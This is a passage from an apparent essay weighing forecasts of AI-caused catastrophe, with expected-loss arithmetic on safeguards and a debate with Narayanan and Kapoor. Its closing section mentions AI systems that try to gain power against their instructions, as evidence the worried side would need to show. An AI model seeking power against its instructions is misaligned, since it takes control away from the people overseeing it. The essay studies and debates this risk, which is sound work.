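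This is a good argument about what to do, but it can't raise a credence, because how bad a catastrophe would be has no bearing on whether it will happen. Ignorance about the size of the loss can still affect the decision. The earlier safeguard costs 15 units and halves the chance of a loss of 100, so it isn't worth buying below 30 per cent. Suppose a forecaster at 20 per cent admits that she doesn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, and gives a 10 per cent chance that the loss would be 10,000 rather than 100. Her expected loss if it happens rises to 1,090, which makes the safeguard worth buying at any probability above about 2.8 per cent. She buys it, though her credence is still 20 per cent. This reasoning uses only a single credence and ordinary expected loss, unlike the cautious rules for people who hold a range of credences.

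Her opponent can make the same argument. The safeguard might do harm that nobody has foreseen, such as delaying cures for decades or helping an oppressive government stay in power. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it does 1,500 units of harm instead of 15, its expected harm is 163.5 units, and the threshold goes back to 30 per cent. So an appeal to stakes also needs a reason to think that the unknown harm from AI is larger than the unknown harm from the safeguard.

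Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this reasoning can turn into Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies any sacrifice, however unlikely the loss. Very large stakes also change what people need to prove. If the catastrophe would certainly cost 100,000 units, the safeguard is worth buying even for someone at the median sceptic's 0.12 per cent, because halving that chance cuts her expected loss by 60 units for a price of 15. But a safeguard that raised the chance by half would add 60 units to her expected loss. With so much at stake, whether the safeguard lowers or raises the chance matters far more than its price, and a forecast of catastrophe doesn't show which it would do.

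A low forecast can't settle the matter either if it already accounts for people's efforts to prevent the catastrophe. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that we would certainly deflect. The probability that it destroys us is about zero, but cancelling the mission to deflect it for that reason would be a mistake. Similarly, three of the worried participants lowered their forecasts because governments had begun to respond to AI, which is not a reason for governments to stop.

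### What each side would have to produce

The sceptics have said they would be moved by real demonstrations of dangers that so far exist mainly in theory. A "yes" on the METR question would supply one, but it would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 1 per cent. Raising it further would require evidence about AI systems' goals, because the sceptics think these could vary hugely and that few would require killing people. The worried group would need to show that systems trained in different ways keep trying to gain power against their instructions, in ordinary use as well as in tests designed to provoke this behaviour. It would also help if, on questions resolved within a few years, predictions that start from a more capable agent did better than predictions that start from slow change.

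The sceptics would have to show that humanity's record of survival still applies once machines are more capable than people. Their confidence depends heavily on institutions noticing trouble and responding, which events can test. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If the response to such an event makes the next one smaller, that will be evidence for a low q, while growing damage will be evidence against it. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, which shows that a government can act quickly, but it acted after the models were out.

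Someone who wants to restrict AI would have to show that the restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe and that its unforeseen harms are unlikely to be as large as the loss it prevents. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions are likely to increase the risk, and they would have to support that claim with the kind of evidence they ask of everyone else.
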